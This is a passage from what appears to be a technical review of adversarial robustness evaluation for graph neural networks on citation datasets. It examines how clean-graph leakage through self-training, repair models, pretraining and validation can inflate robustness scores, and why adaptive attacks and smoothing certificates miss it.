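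$$H^{(0)} = f_\theta(X), \qquad H^{(k)} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2} H^{(k-1)}, \qquad Z = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k H^{(k)}.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the MLP alone, and $\tilde{A}$ is the links plus self-connections, as in the GCN formula. A final step turns $Z$ into class probabilities. The weight $\gamma_0$ applies to a node's own features, $\gamma_1$ to what arrives after one step along the links, and so on. Training sets these weights, which may be negative or zero, together with those of the MLP. If $\gamma_0 = 1$ and the other $\gamma$ weights are zero, GPRGNN is an MLP and no change to the links can affect it.

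Node $v$ from the GCN example shows the effect of the weights. Its own value was 2, and one step along the links gave 1 on the clean graph and −0.75 after the attacker added a link. With only $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ in use, the output is as follows.

| $\gamma_0$ | $\gamma_1$ | Clean output | Output after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

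The added link changes the sign of the output only in the first row. Training can move a GPRGNN from the first row to the third, but it cannot do this for many other networks. APPNP, a related GNN, fixes the weights at $\gamma_k = \alpha(1-\alpha)^k$ for $k < K$ and $\gamma_K = (1-\alpha)^K$. Gosch and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ and $K = 10$, which gives a node's own features a weight of 0.1. The other 0.9 goes to features that have passed along at least one link, however unreliable the links are.

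GPRGNN doesn't ignore links by default. When Chien and colleagues trained it on the clean Cora graph, it learned substantial weights for distant steps, as expected in a graph where linked papers tend to share a topic. On Texas, a graph where linked nodes tend to have different labels, the weights alternated between positive and negative.

Adversarial training changes how much a GPRGNN uses the graph. Gosch and colleagues plotted the weights of inductively trained GPRGNNs. After training against PR-BCD, the largest weights were $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$, with a smaller one at $\gamma_4$ and values close to zero at the odd steps. They interpreted this as the network mostly using a node's own features, since some of a node's information returns to it from its neighbours after two steps. This interpretation is a little loose, because self-connections let a node's own features return at odd steps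 too. They also noted that the weights closely resemble those that Chien and colleagues associated with graphs whose links carry no information. Training with LR-BCD, which adds local budgets, made the network use the graph more.

### Near-flat accuracy with every link's worth of changes

Gosch and colleagues then trained GPRGNN in a way that let it exploit the transductive setting. They used pseudo-labels from the clean graph and attacked the model during training with a budget of 100% of the links. The table shows its accuracy on the clean graph and after test-time attacks with the same budget. Greedy R-BCD is a greedy attack related to PR-BCD, and FGSM (fast gradient sign method) here means an attack that changes the single most damaging link at each step.

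| Graph | Clean | PGD | PR-BCD | Greedy R-BCD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.0% | 81.7% | 81.4% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Cora-ML | 81.8% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.9% |
| CiteSeer | 71.8% | 71.8% | 71.4% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

The largest drop in accuracy was 1.4 percentage points. With a budget of 25% of the links, which is severe by the standards of this literature, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points on any of the three graphs. DICE, an attack that deletes links within a class and adds links between classes, had no harmful effect on Cora-ML or CiteSeer. A GCN trained in the same way lost accuracy rapidly on Cora as the attack grew.

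An attacker who can make as many changes as the graph has links can leave very little of the original citation pattern. A model that still classifies more than 80% of Cora's papers correctly can't be getting much of that accuracy from the attacked links. Gosch and colleagues conclude that GPRGNN had learned to act like an MLP and had memorised pairs of features and pseudo-labels.

This required both self-training and adversarial training. Under self-training alone, the network can predict the pseudo-label from either the clean links or the text. Adversarial training perturbs the links in every round but keeps the pseudo-label fixed, so only the text remains a reliable predictor. Unlike the GCN, GPRGNN can then lower the weights on the links.

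The networks are large enough to memorise labels on this scale. GPRGNN's MLP had 64 hidden units, which on Cora means $1{,}433 \times 64 + 64 \times 7 = 92{,}160$ adjustable weights, not counting constant terms, or about 34 for every paper. On CiteSeer, which has more features and slightly more papers, the ratio is about 71.

On PubMed, the network has only 1.6 weights per paper, because the graph has nearly 20,000 papers and a vocabulary of 500 words. Weight counts are a crude guide to what a network can memorise, but they suggest that memorising pseudo-labels would be harder there. Gosch and colleagues published no equivalent table for PubMed, so the near-flat result is based on Cora, Cora-ML and CiteSeer.

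### MLPs that learn from a GNN

Research with no connection to attacks provides independent evidence. GNNs can be slow in use because each prediction requires fetching a node's neighbours, their neighbours, and so on. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Graph-less Neural Networks*, avoided this by training an MLP to imitate a GNN. The method is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. The teacher computes a vector of class probabilities $z_v$ for each node from the full graph. The student sees only features and minimises

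$$\lambda \sum_{v \in V^L} \ell_{label}(\hat{y}_v, y_v) + (1 - \lambda) \sum_{v \in V} \ell_{teacher}(\hat{y}_v, z_v),$$

where $\hat{y}_v$ is the student's prediction, $V^L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $V$ is the set of all nodes and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums. Apart from the balance and the use of probabilities instead of single labels, this is self-training with an MLP as the final model. In the transductive experiments, $V$ includes the test nodes.

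An MLP trained only on Cora's true labels classified 59.2% of test nodes correctly, while the distilled MLP reached 80.5%, the same as its teacher. On CiteSeer, distillation raised the MLP's accuracy from 59.6% to 71.8%, slightly above the teacher's 70.3%. On PubMed, it raised accuracy from 67.6% to 75.4%, level with the teacher. *VQGraph* (2023) later reported 76.1% on CiteSeer for a distilled MLP and 70.5% for its teacher, also in the transductive setting.

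Zhang and colleagues didn't attack these models, but an evasion attack on links cannot change a trained MLP's predictions, because the MLP doesn't take links as input. Its robust accuracy therefore equals its clean accuracy at every budget. A benchmark that trains transductively and then alters only links would rate the distilled MLP as perfectly robust, with clean accuracy matching a GNN's. This holds on PubMed too, where the GPRGNN result is missing.

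They also measured how much link information the student had absorbed. With $\hat{Y}$ for the matrix of predicted probabilities, they computed

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\hat{Y}^T A \hat{Y})}{\mathrm{Tr}(\hat{Y}^T D \hat{Y})},$$

where $D$ holds the number of links of each node and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The ratio approaches 1 when linked nodes receive the same confident prediction. Averaged over five datasets, it was 0.92 for the GNN, 0.76 for the ordinary MLP and 0.90 for the distilled one. Distillation thus closed about 85% of the gap in agreement with the links, although the student never received a link as input.

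The evidence so far could mean that the student memorised individual papers or that it learned something general about words and topics. To distinguish between these, Zhang and colleagues hid a random 20% of the test nodes, with all their links, from both teacher and student. The table compares accuracy on the hidden nodes with accuracy on the 80% that stayed in the training graph.

| Graph | Test nodes | Teacher GNN | MLP on true labels | Distilled MLP |
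|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Seen | 78.78% | 58.95% | 79.39% |
| Cora | Unseen | 81.33% | 59.09% | 73.82% |
| CiteSeer | Seen | 68.04% | 59.75% | 69.28% |
| CiteSeer | Unseen | 69.75% | 60.06% | 69.25% |
| PubMed | Seen | 74.78% | 66.79% | 74.81% |
| PubMed | Unseen | 75.26% | 66.85% | 74.30% |

On Cora, the distilled MLP did 5.6 points worse on unseen papers than on seen ones, even though its teacher did better on the unseen ones, which suggests that the MLP memorized something about the seen papers. Distillation still improved the MLP by 14.7 points on unseen papers, compared with 20.4 on seen ones, so roughly 70% of the benefit carried over to papers that contributed nothing to training. On CiteSeer and PubMed, more than 90% carried over, and the differences between seen and unseen papers are well within the variation between runs.

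A model that ignores links keeps the same accuracy under link attacks whether or not it has memorised anything, so GPRGNN's near-flat accuracy alone is not evidence of memorisation. Memorisation can, however, raise that accuracy. An MLP that has learned from pseudo-labels which words go with which topics can score well on new papers, and it is then genuinely robust to link attacks. Only its extra accuracy on papers it saw in training counts as inflation. By that measure, GPRGNN may have memorised a good deal on Cora and needed to memorise very little on CiteSeer.

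### Self-training also helps on unseen papers

Gosch and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against the view that self-training helps only through leakage. In their inductive experiments, they hid 10% of the nodes until evaluation and created pseudo-labels only for the remaining unlabelled nodes, so no information about the test papers could reach the model this way. The table shows robust accuracy under PR-BCD with a budget of 25%. They reported most of these results as differences from an ordinary GCN, so the table adds those differences to the GCN's accuracy. The last column is for models trained against PR-BCD with a budget of 20%.

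| Graph | Model | Normal training | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 44.1% | 48.7% | 49.1% |
| Cora | GPRGNN | 52.0% | 60.8% | 66.3% |
| Cora-ML | GCN | 38.0% | 44.3% | 44.7% |
| Cora-ML | GPRGNN | 46.6% | 54.9% | 69.0% |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 38.0% | 45.5% | 43.8% |
| CiteSeer | GPRGNN | 45.9% | 57.6% | 64.3% |
| PubMed | GCN | 39.3% | 42.2% | 44.6% |
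| PubMed | GPRGNN | 42.7% | 50.8% | 68.8% |

Self-training alone made GPRGNN 8 to 12 points more robust on papers it had never seen. On CiteSeer, it raised GPRGNN from 45.9% to 57.6%, and adversarial training added another 6.7 points. None of these gains can come from clean-graph leakage. On Cora-ML and PubMed, adversarial training contributed more than self-training did, so it is a useful defence in its own right when the network can adjust its use of links. These experiments always paired adversarial training with self-training, so it remains open whether adversarial training alone would also do harm in the inductive setting.

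In the GCN rows, self-training raised robust accuracy on Cora by 4.6 points and adversarial training added 0.4. On CiteSeer, adding adversarial training lowered it. Gosch and colleagues found much the same pattern in the transductive setting and attributed it to leakage, but here there was nothing to leak, so the pattern doesn't identify leakage. A larger gain from self-training with the test papers in the training graph than without them would identify it.

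The published numbers allow only a rough comparison of that kind for the GCN. The defence by Xu and colleagues gained 6.0 points on Cora and 3.8 on CiteSeer at a budget of 5%, with the test papers present during training. In the inductive experiments, a GCN with both kinds of training gained 2.3 and 2.5 points under PR-BCD at 5%. The larger transductive gains are consistent with leakage, but the two experiments also differ in their attacks, splits and training budgets, any of which could account for a few points.

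The gap is wider for GPRGNN. Under a PR-BCD attack with a 25% budget, the transductive version with both pseudo-labels and adversarial training kept 81.6% accuracy on Cora, 81.7% on Cora-ML and 71.7% on CiteSeer, while the inductive version kept 66.3%, 69.0% and 64.3%. The difference can't all be attributed to leakage, because the transductive models trained against a budget of 100% and the inductive ones against only 20%. The smaller budget pushed the inductive models less strongly to ignore the links.

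The distilled MLP gives some idea of how well a model can classify unseen papers without using links. It scored 73.8% on Cora and 69.3% on CiteSeer, and no link attack could have lowered either score. If GPRGNN could do as well without links, its transductive score would overstate its robustness on new papers by about 8 points on Cora, instead of 15, and by 2 or 3 on CiteSeer. These estimates are approximate because they combine studies with different splits and networks. Still, they suggest that the inflation on these graphs is real, varies considerably from one graph to another, and is smaller than the flat curves alone would imply.

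## Clean-graph access through graph repair, pretraining and model selection

Pseudo-labels are the best-documented way for clean test data to end up in a finished model, but other steps of an experiment also use the clean graph. Some defences train a second network to repair damaged graphs. Others pretrain on every node before using any labels, and almost every experiment uses validation nodes to choose its settings. A language model may have been trained on the papers in Cora before it was tested on that dataset. The effect of each step depends on whether it used the graph before the attacker altered it, and on how much of that graph it could retain.

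### Repair models that learn from the clean graph

A repair defence tries to undo an attack before the classifier receives the graph. Older versions follow a fixed rule, such as deleting links between papers that have few words in common. Newer ones train a generative model on clean graphs and use it to correct damaged ones. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes DiffSP, a method of this kind. It is built around a diffusion model, a network that learns to reverse random damage.

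Training damages the clean adjacency matrix on purpose. At a noise level $\bar\alpha$, each pair of nodes keeps its state (linked or unlinked) with probability $\bar\alpha$. Otherwise it takes a new state at random, in proportion to how common links are in the graph. DiffSP's copy of Cora has 5,278 links among 3,665,278 possible pairs, or about 0.14%. With $\bar\alpha = 0.5$, roughly 2,640 of the original links would survive and about as many random ones would appear. The network has to recover the original matrix $A^{(0)}$ from the damaged one $A^{(t)}$, where $t$ counts the steps of damage, by minimising

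$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta\big(A^{(0)} \mid A^{(t)}, t\big)\right].$$

DiffSP's network can learn to reconstruct the clean graph from regularities, such as papers with similar texts tending to cite each other, or by learning which particular papers cite each other in Cora. The loss doesn't distinguish between the two. With only one graph to train on, a network that returned Cora's clean adjacency matrix for every input would reach the lowest possible loss, and it would be the same as the storing defence in Gosch and colleagues' proof. DiffSP leaves the node features unchanged, so a paper's text could still identify it after an attack on its links.

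For node classification, Luo and colleagues use a transductive split with 10% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They describe training on clean data, in batches of subgraphs, and attacking at test time. Since there is only one Cora graph, the repair network learned from the clean version of the graph that the attacker later altered, which is clean-graph leakage whether or not it affected the scores. Because 80% of the papers were in the test set, about 96% of the links in the network's training data involved at least one test paper.

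The table shows accuracy under six attacks. Nettack makes five changes for each of 40 selected nodes. MinMax repeatedly retrains its own model while searching for damaging links, and Random only adds links. Percentages other than the accuracies are shares of the graph's links.

| Attack | Budget | Cora, GCN | Cora, DiffSP | CiteSeer, GCN | CiteSeer, DiffSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 10% | 55.6% | 75.1% | 45.1% | 64.4% |
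| Greedy R-BCD | 10% | 66.3% | 76.8% | 50.6% | 65.6% |
| Nettack | 5 per node | 49.3% | 77.8% | 60.8% | 78.8% |
| MinMax | 10% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 52.1% | 61.6% |
| DICE | 20% | 69.6% | 76.0% | 57.5% | 65.4% |
| Random | 30% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 56.2% | 66.8% |

Excluding Nettack, which uses very few nodes, the GCN's accuracy on Cora varies by about 15 percentage points across attacks, while DiffSP's varies by less than 3. A network would produce this pattern if it had memorised most of Cora or if it was good at recognising false links.

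Several other results suggest that DiffSP had not simply memorised its graphs. For example, on Photo, a network of products that people buy together, DiffSP scored 84.6% under the Random attack, while the ordinary GCN scored 85.4%. Both use a two-layer GCN as the classifier, so DiffSP should have scored at least as high as the ordinary GCN if it had reproduced the clean graph perfectly.

The design also limits how far a remembered graph can replace the attacked one. DiffSP first estimates which nodes an attacker has affected, using the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ from a node to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the classifier's last hidden layer:

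$$\Gamma = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

A node with distances of 1, 2 and 4 gets a score of 1.4, while one with distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 gets 7.1. DiffSP treats a high score as a sign of an attack and applies more noise to links between high-scoring nodes. During repair, a second mechanism steers the result towards the attacked graph so that the network doesn't generate some other plausible graph. Accuracy fell when Luo and colleagues removed either mechanism, which would not have happened if the network could restore Cora from memory.

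The best evidence that DiffSP learns something general comes from a different task, graph classification, where each example is a whole graph. The repair network trains on 80% of the graphs and the attacker alters a separate 10%, so the network never receives the clean version of a test graph. On IMDB-BINARY, a collection of small graphs about films, DiffSP kept 74.1% accuracy under the PR-BCD attack, compared with 50.9% for a GCN. A repair network trained on a related collection, IMDB-MULTI, did almost as well, at 73.9%.

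These results show that DiffSP can work without leakage, but not how much it gained from leakage on Cora. In IMDB-BINARY, the network can generalise from many graphs averaging about 20 nodes each, whereas Cora is a single graph with 2,708 nodes. The evaluation lacks a node-classification test in which the repair network trains without the test papers.

Luo and colleagues evaluated DiffSP and twelve comparison methods in the same transductive setting, but the methods differ in how well they can exploit access to the clean graph. A network whose training target is the clean adjacency matrix can store links very well, while a GCN or a fixed rule that deletes links between dissimilar texts has no good way to store them. Part of DiffSP's lead on Cora and CiteSeer could therefore come from this difference.

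### Pretraining on the whole graph

In pretraining, the experimenter trains a network without labels before fine-tuning it on the labelled nodes. Pretraining can therefore use every node, and in a transductive experiment it normally does. A common form is contrastive learning, which makes two versions of each node's data and trains the network to give both versions similar vectors, while keeping the vectors of different nodes apart.

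If one version comes mainly from a paper's text and the other from its links, the network learns to predict from the text what the clean links would have shown. An attacker who changes the links later can't alter what the network has already learned. This resembles storing pseudo-labels, except that the network stores a vector for each paper instead of a topic.

A more direct case is a method, such as the transductive version of Planetoid, that learns a separate vector for each node from the clean links and looks it up at test time, so the vector stays the same whatever the attacker does to the graph. A classifier that relied only on these vectors would be perfectly robust to changes in links, for the same reason as the storing defence.

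GSR, one of DiffSP's comparison methods, uses contrastive pretraining to estimate how likely each link is, then adjusts the graph before fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues report that it averaged 73.2% on Cora over the MinMax, DICE and Random attacks, compared with 66.6% for the GCN. On CiteSeer it averaged 60.4%, compared with 55.2% for the GCN.

In a transductive evasion test, GSR's pretraining would have included the clean test papers. But GSR also changes the graph, which alone could account for gains of 5 to 7 points. Even if pretraining caused the gains, the network may have learned something about words and topics that would work just as well on new papers. Separating these explanations would require pretraining once with the test papers and once without them. No one has made that comparison, so it is reasonable to suspect that pretraining inflated the results, but the effect has not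 been measured.

### TAGR and settings chosen on the clean graph

Repair methods need not receive the clean graph. In *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, Goel and Kanniainen (2026) tested a method called TAGR by adding or deleting links at random, repairing the damaged graph, and then training a GNN on the result. Their experiments resemble poisoning tests because the damage precedes training, although it is random rather than chosen by an attacker.

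TAGR doesn't train a repair network. It calculates a new adjacency matrix directly:

$$\tilde{A} = A \odot R_\lambda + A^{\text{GFN}}.$$

Here $A$ is the damaged graph, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. $A^{\text{GFN}}$ adds links between each paper and the few unlinked papers whose texts are most similar to its own. $R_\lambda$ multiplies the weight of each existing link by $1 + \lambda\tanh(s)$, kept between 0.5 and 1.5. The score $s$ is higher when the two papers have similar texts and share neighbours. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $s = -1$, for example, a link keeps about 62% of its weight. TAGR therefore weakens false links by at most half and doesn't remove them.

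The comparison also includes RS-GNN, which does learn to repair graphs. It received the same damaged graph as TAGR. The table shows accuracy after Goel and Kanniainen added random links numbering 90% of the original links. All three methods use a GCN as the classifier.

| Graph | GCN, undamaged | GCN | TAGR | RS-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.9% | 67.9% | 72.3% | 74.8% |
| Cora-ML | 82.7% | 69.7% | 72.3% | 77.4% |
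| CiteSeer | 65.9% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 66.4% |
| PubMed | 76.5% | 68.1% | 70.2% | 67.4% |

RS-GNN improved on the GCN by 7 to 10 points on three of the graphs without training on the clean links. Learned repair can therefore help without leakage, at least against random links. TAGR reached 72.3% on Cora with or without reweighting existing links, so its gain there came entirely from text similarity. The texts were undamaged, which is legitimate in a test of damage to links.

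The TAGR experiment uses the clean graph in one step, to choose the repair settings. Goel and Kanniainen select them by validation accuracy on that graph, separately for each dataset and type of GNN, and then keep them fixed at every level of damage to avoid tuning the method to the damage it will be tested on. Predictions for validation papers can draw on nearby test papers, so clean test data can influence which settings are chosen.

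This step passes on only the choice of settings. If the search covers 128 combinations, that choice carries at most 7 bits of information. Specifying which pairs of papers in Cora are linked takes about 57,000 bits, and specifying one of seven topics for each of 1,000 test papers takes about 2,800, so the choice can't contain a useful copy of the links or the topics.

A choice among a few settings can still matter if one of them controls how heavily the model relies on the links. Relying on links works better on a clean graph, so settings tuned on one would tend to leave the model more exposed to false links. Validating on the clean graph would then lower the score on the damaged graph rather than inflate it. Goel and Kanniainen didn't measure the effect in either direction.

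Early stopping similarly keeps the version of the model that had the best validation accuracy during training. Choosing one of 1,000 versions conveys at most 10 bits of information. This adds little in a transductive evasion test, because the model already trains on the clean graph. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* uses validation nodes both for early stopping and for choosing settings, with and without defences. This matters more in its poisoning tests, where clean validation nodes could be the model's only source of information about the clean graph.

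### What can leak in a poisoning test

A model in a poisoning test trains on the altered graph, so information about the clean links can reach it only through another step. An experimenter might create pseudo-labels before the attack, reuse a repair network trained on the clean graph, or check validation accuracy on clean links. The first two could leak a great deal of information, but validation accuracy alone reveals very little.

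Research on label poisoning has measured a related problem. These attacks change the labels of a few training nodes but leave the features and links alone. *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2023) identified five common errors in how researchers had tested such attacks. Correcting them changed performance on Cora-ML by up to 19.37%. The fuller version, *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024), lists six errors.

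| Pitfall in earlier tests | Correction | Does it involve clean data? |
|---|---|---|
| Far more validation labels than training labels, such as 500 and 140 on Cora-ML | Sets of equal size | Indirectly, because the large set was clean |
| No standard deviation across splits | Mean and standard deviation over ten splits | No |
| Attacks tested only on undefended models | Tests on models designed for wrong labels | No |
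| Equal numbers of labels for each class | Random selection of labelled nodes | No |
| Default settings, tuned earlier on clean labels | Tuning within each experiment | Yes |
| Clean validation labels | The attack covers training and validation labels | Yes |

Clean validation labels made models look more robust than they were, because an experimenter could use them to stop training before the model overfit the false labels. Every attack did more damage when it also covered the validation labels. Lingam and colleagues add that keeping the validation labels clean makes little sense in practice, because someone with a clean validation set could train on it and ignore the poisoned labels. The clean set would also be larger, with 500 labels compared with 140 possibly poisoned ones.

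Clean labels are valuable because a model trained on few labels is very sensitive to errors in them. On a tiny version of Cora-ML, Lingam and colleagues tried every possible change to the labels. The most damaging change to a single label reduced a GCN's average accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%.

Default settings had the opposite effect and made the attacks look stronger, because earlier researchers had tuned them on clean labels and they worked poorly on poisoned ones. Trying 20 combinations of settings recovered much of the lost accuracy. After this tuning, the attack with the best reported results did no more damage than random changes when 5% or 15% of the labels were changed. Switching to randomly selected labelled nodes had an even larger average effect.

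After Lingam and colleagues corrected all the errors, the strongest of the earlier attacks did about 9% less damage on Cora-ML, averaged over several models. Together, the errors had made GNNs look less robust, although the clean validation labels alone had made them look more robust. It isn't safe to assume that clean data always inflates a result.

The clean data here consisted of labels for validation nodes, not test papers or their links, so none of this is clean-graph leakage in the strict sense. In label poisoning, the model may use the clean links because the attacker can't change them. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies the same principle to a group of classifiers. It divides whatever the attacker may alter (labels, links or both) among the classifiers and gives each of them all the data the attacker can't alter. A test of link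 poisoning that followed Lingam and colleagues' correction would let the attacker alter the links of validation nodes before the experimenter chose any settings.

Clean test labels are a separate matter because accuracy can't be calculated without them. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) tracks accuracy on a clean-labelled test set during training. This is harmless as a record of progress, but it would become leakage if the experimenter used those results to choose which version of the model to report.

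### Language models that may have read the papers

Researchers increasingly use language models to classify the papers in these three datasets from their text. All three datasets were in use by 2016, so the papers are older than any current language model, and many have probably been online for years. A model's training data could include their abstracts and reference lists, as well as the dataset files, which contain the true topics.

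This exposure could raise robust accuracy if the language model had memorised a paper's topic or references and could retrieve them from the paper's text, because false links would then affect predictions less. An inductive split does not prevent this, because the language model may have been trained on the test papers years before the experiment.

In *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared GNNs with systems built on language models across ten datasets, including Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. Exposure to the clean data during pretraining might affect this kind of comparison. Following Gosch and colleagues, they used inductive splits for evasion attacks and warned that in a mismatched setting a model can resist attacks by memorising. Three earlier benchmarks they reviewed, all involving language models, had tested evasion transductively, so a model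 could see the clean test papers during the experiment as well as in its original training.

Under evasion attacks on links, a language model fine-tuned on the texts of papers and their neighbours did better than most GNN defences, even though it had no defence of its own. One possible explanation is that the model recalled the papers. A simpler one, which requires no memory of individual papers, is that it extracts information from text well and gives the links less weight. Lei and colleagues also found that models depend less on links, and are less vulnerable to link attacks, in datasets where the text is informative, such as PubMed.

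Attacks on text also don't show whether a model relies on careful reading or recognises papers by their text. When Lei and colleagues replaced the text of 40% of the test nodes, the fine-tuned model's performance dropped sharply. This would happen in either case, because both depend on the original text.

Two findings count weakly against extensive recall. When Lei and colleagues replaced the text of 80% of the training nodes, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on CiteSeer fell by 25%, while most GNNs lost 5% to 10%. If the model had known the topics of the test papers, poor training text should have hurt it less, although it still had to learn the classification task from that text. *Are LLMs Better GNN Helpers?* (Wang, Kharel and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that use a language model to write extra text for a GNN. When the graph had only mild damage, these methods did worse than simpler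 ones without a language model. The generated text also tended to be similar across classes, which would be unexpected if the model knew each paper in detail.

None of these experiments tests exposure directly. A direct test on Cora or PubMed could give a model only a paper's title and ask for the paper's references, or compare the model's robustness on old papers with its robustness on papers published after its training ended. Exposure is plausible, but without such results, its effect on robust accuracy is unknown.

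The table lists the routes in order of the strength of the evidence for an effect on accuracy under attack.

| Route | Clean data involved | Evidence of access | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean validation labels in label poisoning | Validation labels | Lingam and colleagues found it in all the earlier attacks they examined | Measured: it raises accuracy |
| Default settings in label poisoning | Labels used in earlier tuning | Also found in all of those attacks | Measured: it lowers accuracy |
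| Repair network trained on the clean graph | Features and links of test nodes | Luo and colleagues describe this setup for DiffSP | Unmeasured; steady accuracy on Cora fits recall, but results on Photo count against a complete copy |
| Pretraining on the clean graph | Features and links of test nodes | Follows from the transductive setup for GSR | Unmeasured |
| Settings chosen on the clean graph | Test links, through validation accuracy | Goel and Kanniainen state this for TAGR | Unmeasured; too little information to store the graph, and the effect could go either way |
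| Language model's earlier reading | Text and references, possibly labels | Plausible but unconfirmed | Unmeasured |

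## Why stronger attacks, certificates and repeated splits miss the leak

When a defence reports high robust accuracy, reviewers usually ask for stronger attacks, a mathematical guarantee or results on more splits of the data. These checks have exposed many weak defences, but attacks and guarantees measure how much a model's predictions change when the links change, and extra splits measure how much the score depends on which nodes have labels. A model that stored its predictions while the graph was clean can do well on all three.

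### Adaptive attacks

Researchers have often tested a defence by finding link changes that harm an ordinary GCN, then running the defence on the altered graph. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) showed how misleading this can be. They sorted 49 published defences into categories, chose seven before running any experiments, and built an adaptive attack against each one, using full knowledge of the model, its weights, the data and the defence. On average, these attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. Against attacks on the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN.

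One of the seven, Jaccard-GCN, deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features. An attacker who knows this can evade the filter by adding only links it will keep. A first working attack took about half an hour to build.

An adaptive attack searches for harmful link changes, but if a model ignores the links, there are none to find, even for an attacker who can read its weights. The attack correctly shows that the model resists link changes on this graph, but not whether it would do equally well on new papers, for which it has no stored predictions.

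Stronger attacks can make a leaky defence look better by comparison. The evolutionary attack in *EvA* lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best previous attack. A model that ignores links would lose no additional accuracy, so its lead over models that use links would grow.

Mujkanovic and colleagues also published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A model that ignores links passes it automatically. In their own evasion tests, they trained each model on the clean graph, although they noted that evasion is mainly of interest for inductive learning. They left out adversarial training, the family of defences in which pseudo-labels caused the problem, so their results provide little evidence for or against leakage.

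### Gradient masking

A model can also resist an attack because of gradient masking. Gradient-based attacks use the model's response to tiny changes in a link's strength to choose which links to change. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes these responses zero, unstable or misleading while larger changes still do harm.

Two models show the difference in the earlier example of node $v$, where the attacker wants to add a link of strength $a$ between $v$ and $e$. The first is a defence that rounds $a$ to 0 or 1 before passing the graph to the GCN. The second is a GPRGNN with $\gamma_0 = 1$ and every other $\gamma_k = 0$, so it ignores the links.

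| Model | Slope at $a = 0$ | Output without the link | Output with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN with rounding | 0 | 1.00 | −0.75 |
| GPRGNN that ignores links | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A gradient-based attack gets no guidance from either model. For the first model, the attacker can leave out the rounding during the search, find that the link is harmful, and then test it on the intact defence. The same approach would find nothing in the second model, because the link does not harm it.

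Mujkanovic and colleagues used the same idea on SVD-GCN, a defence that replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler, low-rank approximation (LRA) to filter out suspicious links. The gradients through this step are very unstable. They therefore replaced it during the search with

$$\text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \odot \text{Weight}(A),$$

where $\delta A$ holds the attacker's changes and the weights estimate how much of each change would get through the filter. This version has usable gradients. The changes it found brought the real defence below 24% accuracy on Cora-ML with a budget of only 2% of the links.

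Attacks that don't use gradients provide another check. For attacks on single nodes, Mujkanovic and colleagues also tried every possible single change at each step and kept the most harmful one. *EvA* starts with many random sets of changes, ranks them by the model's accuracy after each set, and repeatedly combines and alters the most harmful ones. It needs only the model's predictions, so masked gradients don't hinder it.

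If a wide range of these attacks fails, gradient masking is unlikely to be the reason, but stored predictions could still be. The near-flat GPRGNN curves described earlier are an example, since even DICE, which uses no gradients, did no harm.

### Smoothing certificates

An attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no attack up to a given size changes a prediction. Both concern only whether predictions change, so a certificate misses the leak too.

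Randomized smoothing can certify almost any classifier. It makes many noisy copies of the graph, classifies a node in each copy and takes a majority vote. In one common version, the noise removes each link with probability $p_-$ and links each unlinked pair of nodes with probability $p_+$. Gosch and colleagues used $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0.01$.

Suppose a node receives the label "theory" in 90% of noisy copies of the clean graph, and an attacker adds one link. In noisy copies of the clean graph, that pair of nodes is unlinked 99% of the time. In noisy copies of the attacked graph, it is unlinked only 60% of the time, because the noise has to remove the new link. The certificate assumes the worst case, in which all the votes for "theory" came from copies where the pair was unlinked. The label would then keep at least

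$$\frac{0.9}{0.99} \times 0.6 = 0.55$$

of the votes. This is still a majority, so no single added link can change the prediction. With two added links the bound falls to 0.33 and the certificate fails.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, set out the general calculation as a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_{h_q \in [0,1]} \sum_q h_q \tilde{t}_q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_q h_q t_q = p.$$

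Here $q$ runs over groups of noisy graphs. A noisy copy falls into group $q$ with probability $t_q$ if it came from the clean graph and $\tilde{t}_q$ if it came from the attacked one. $h_q$ is the share of group $q$ that receives the label, and $p$ is the label's overall share of votes on the clean graph.

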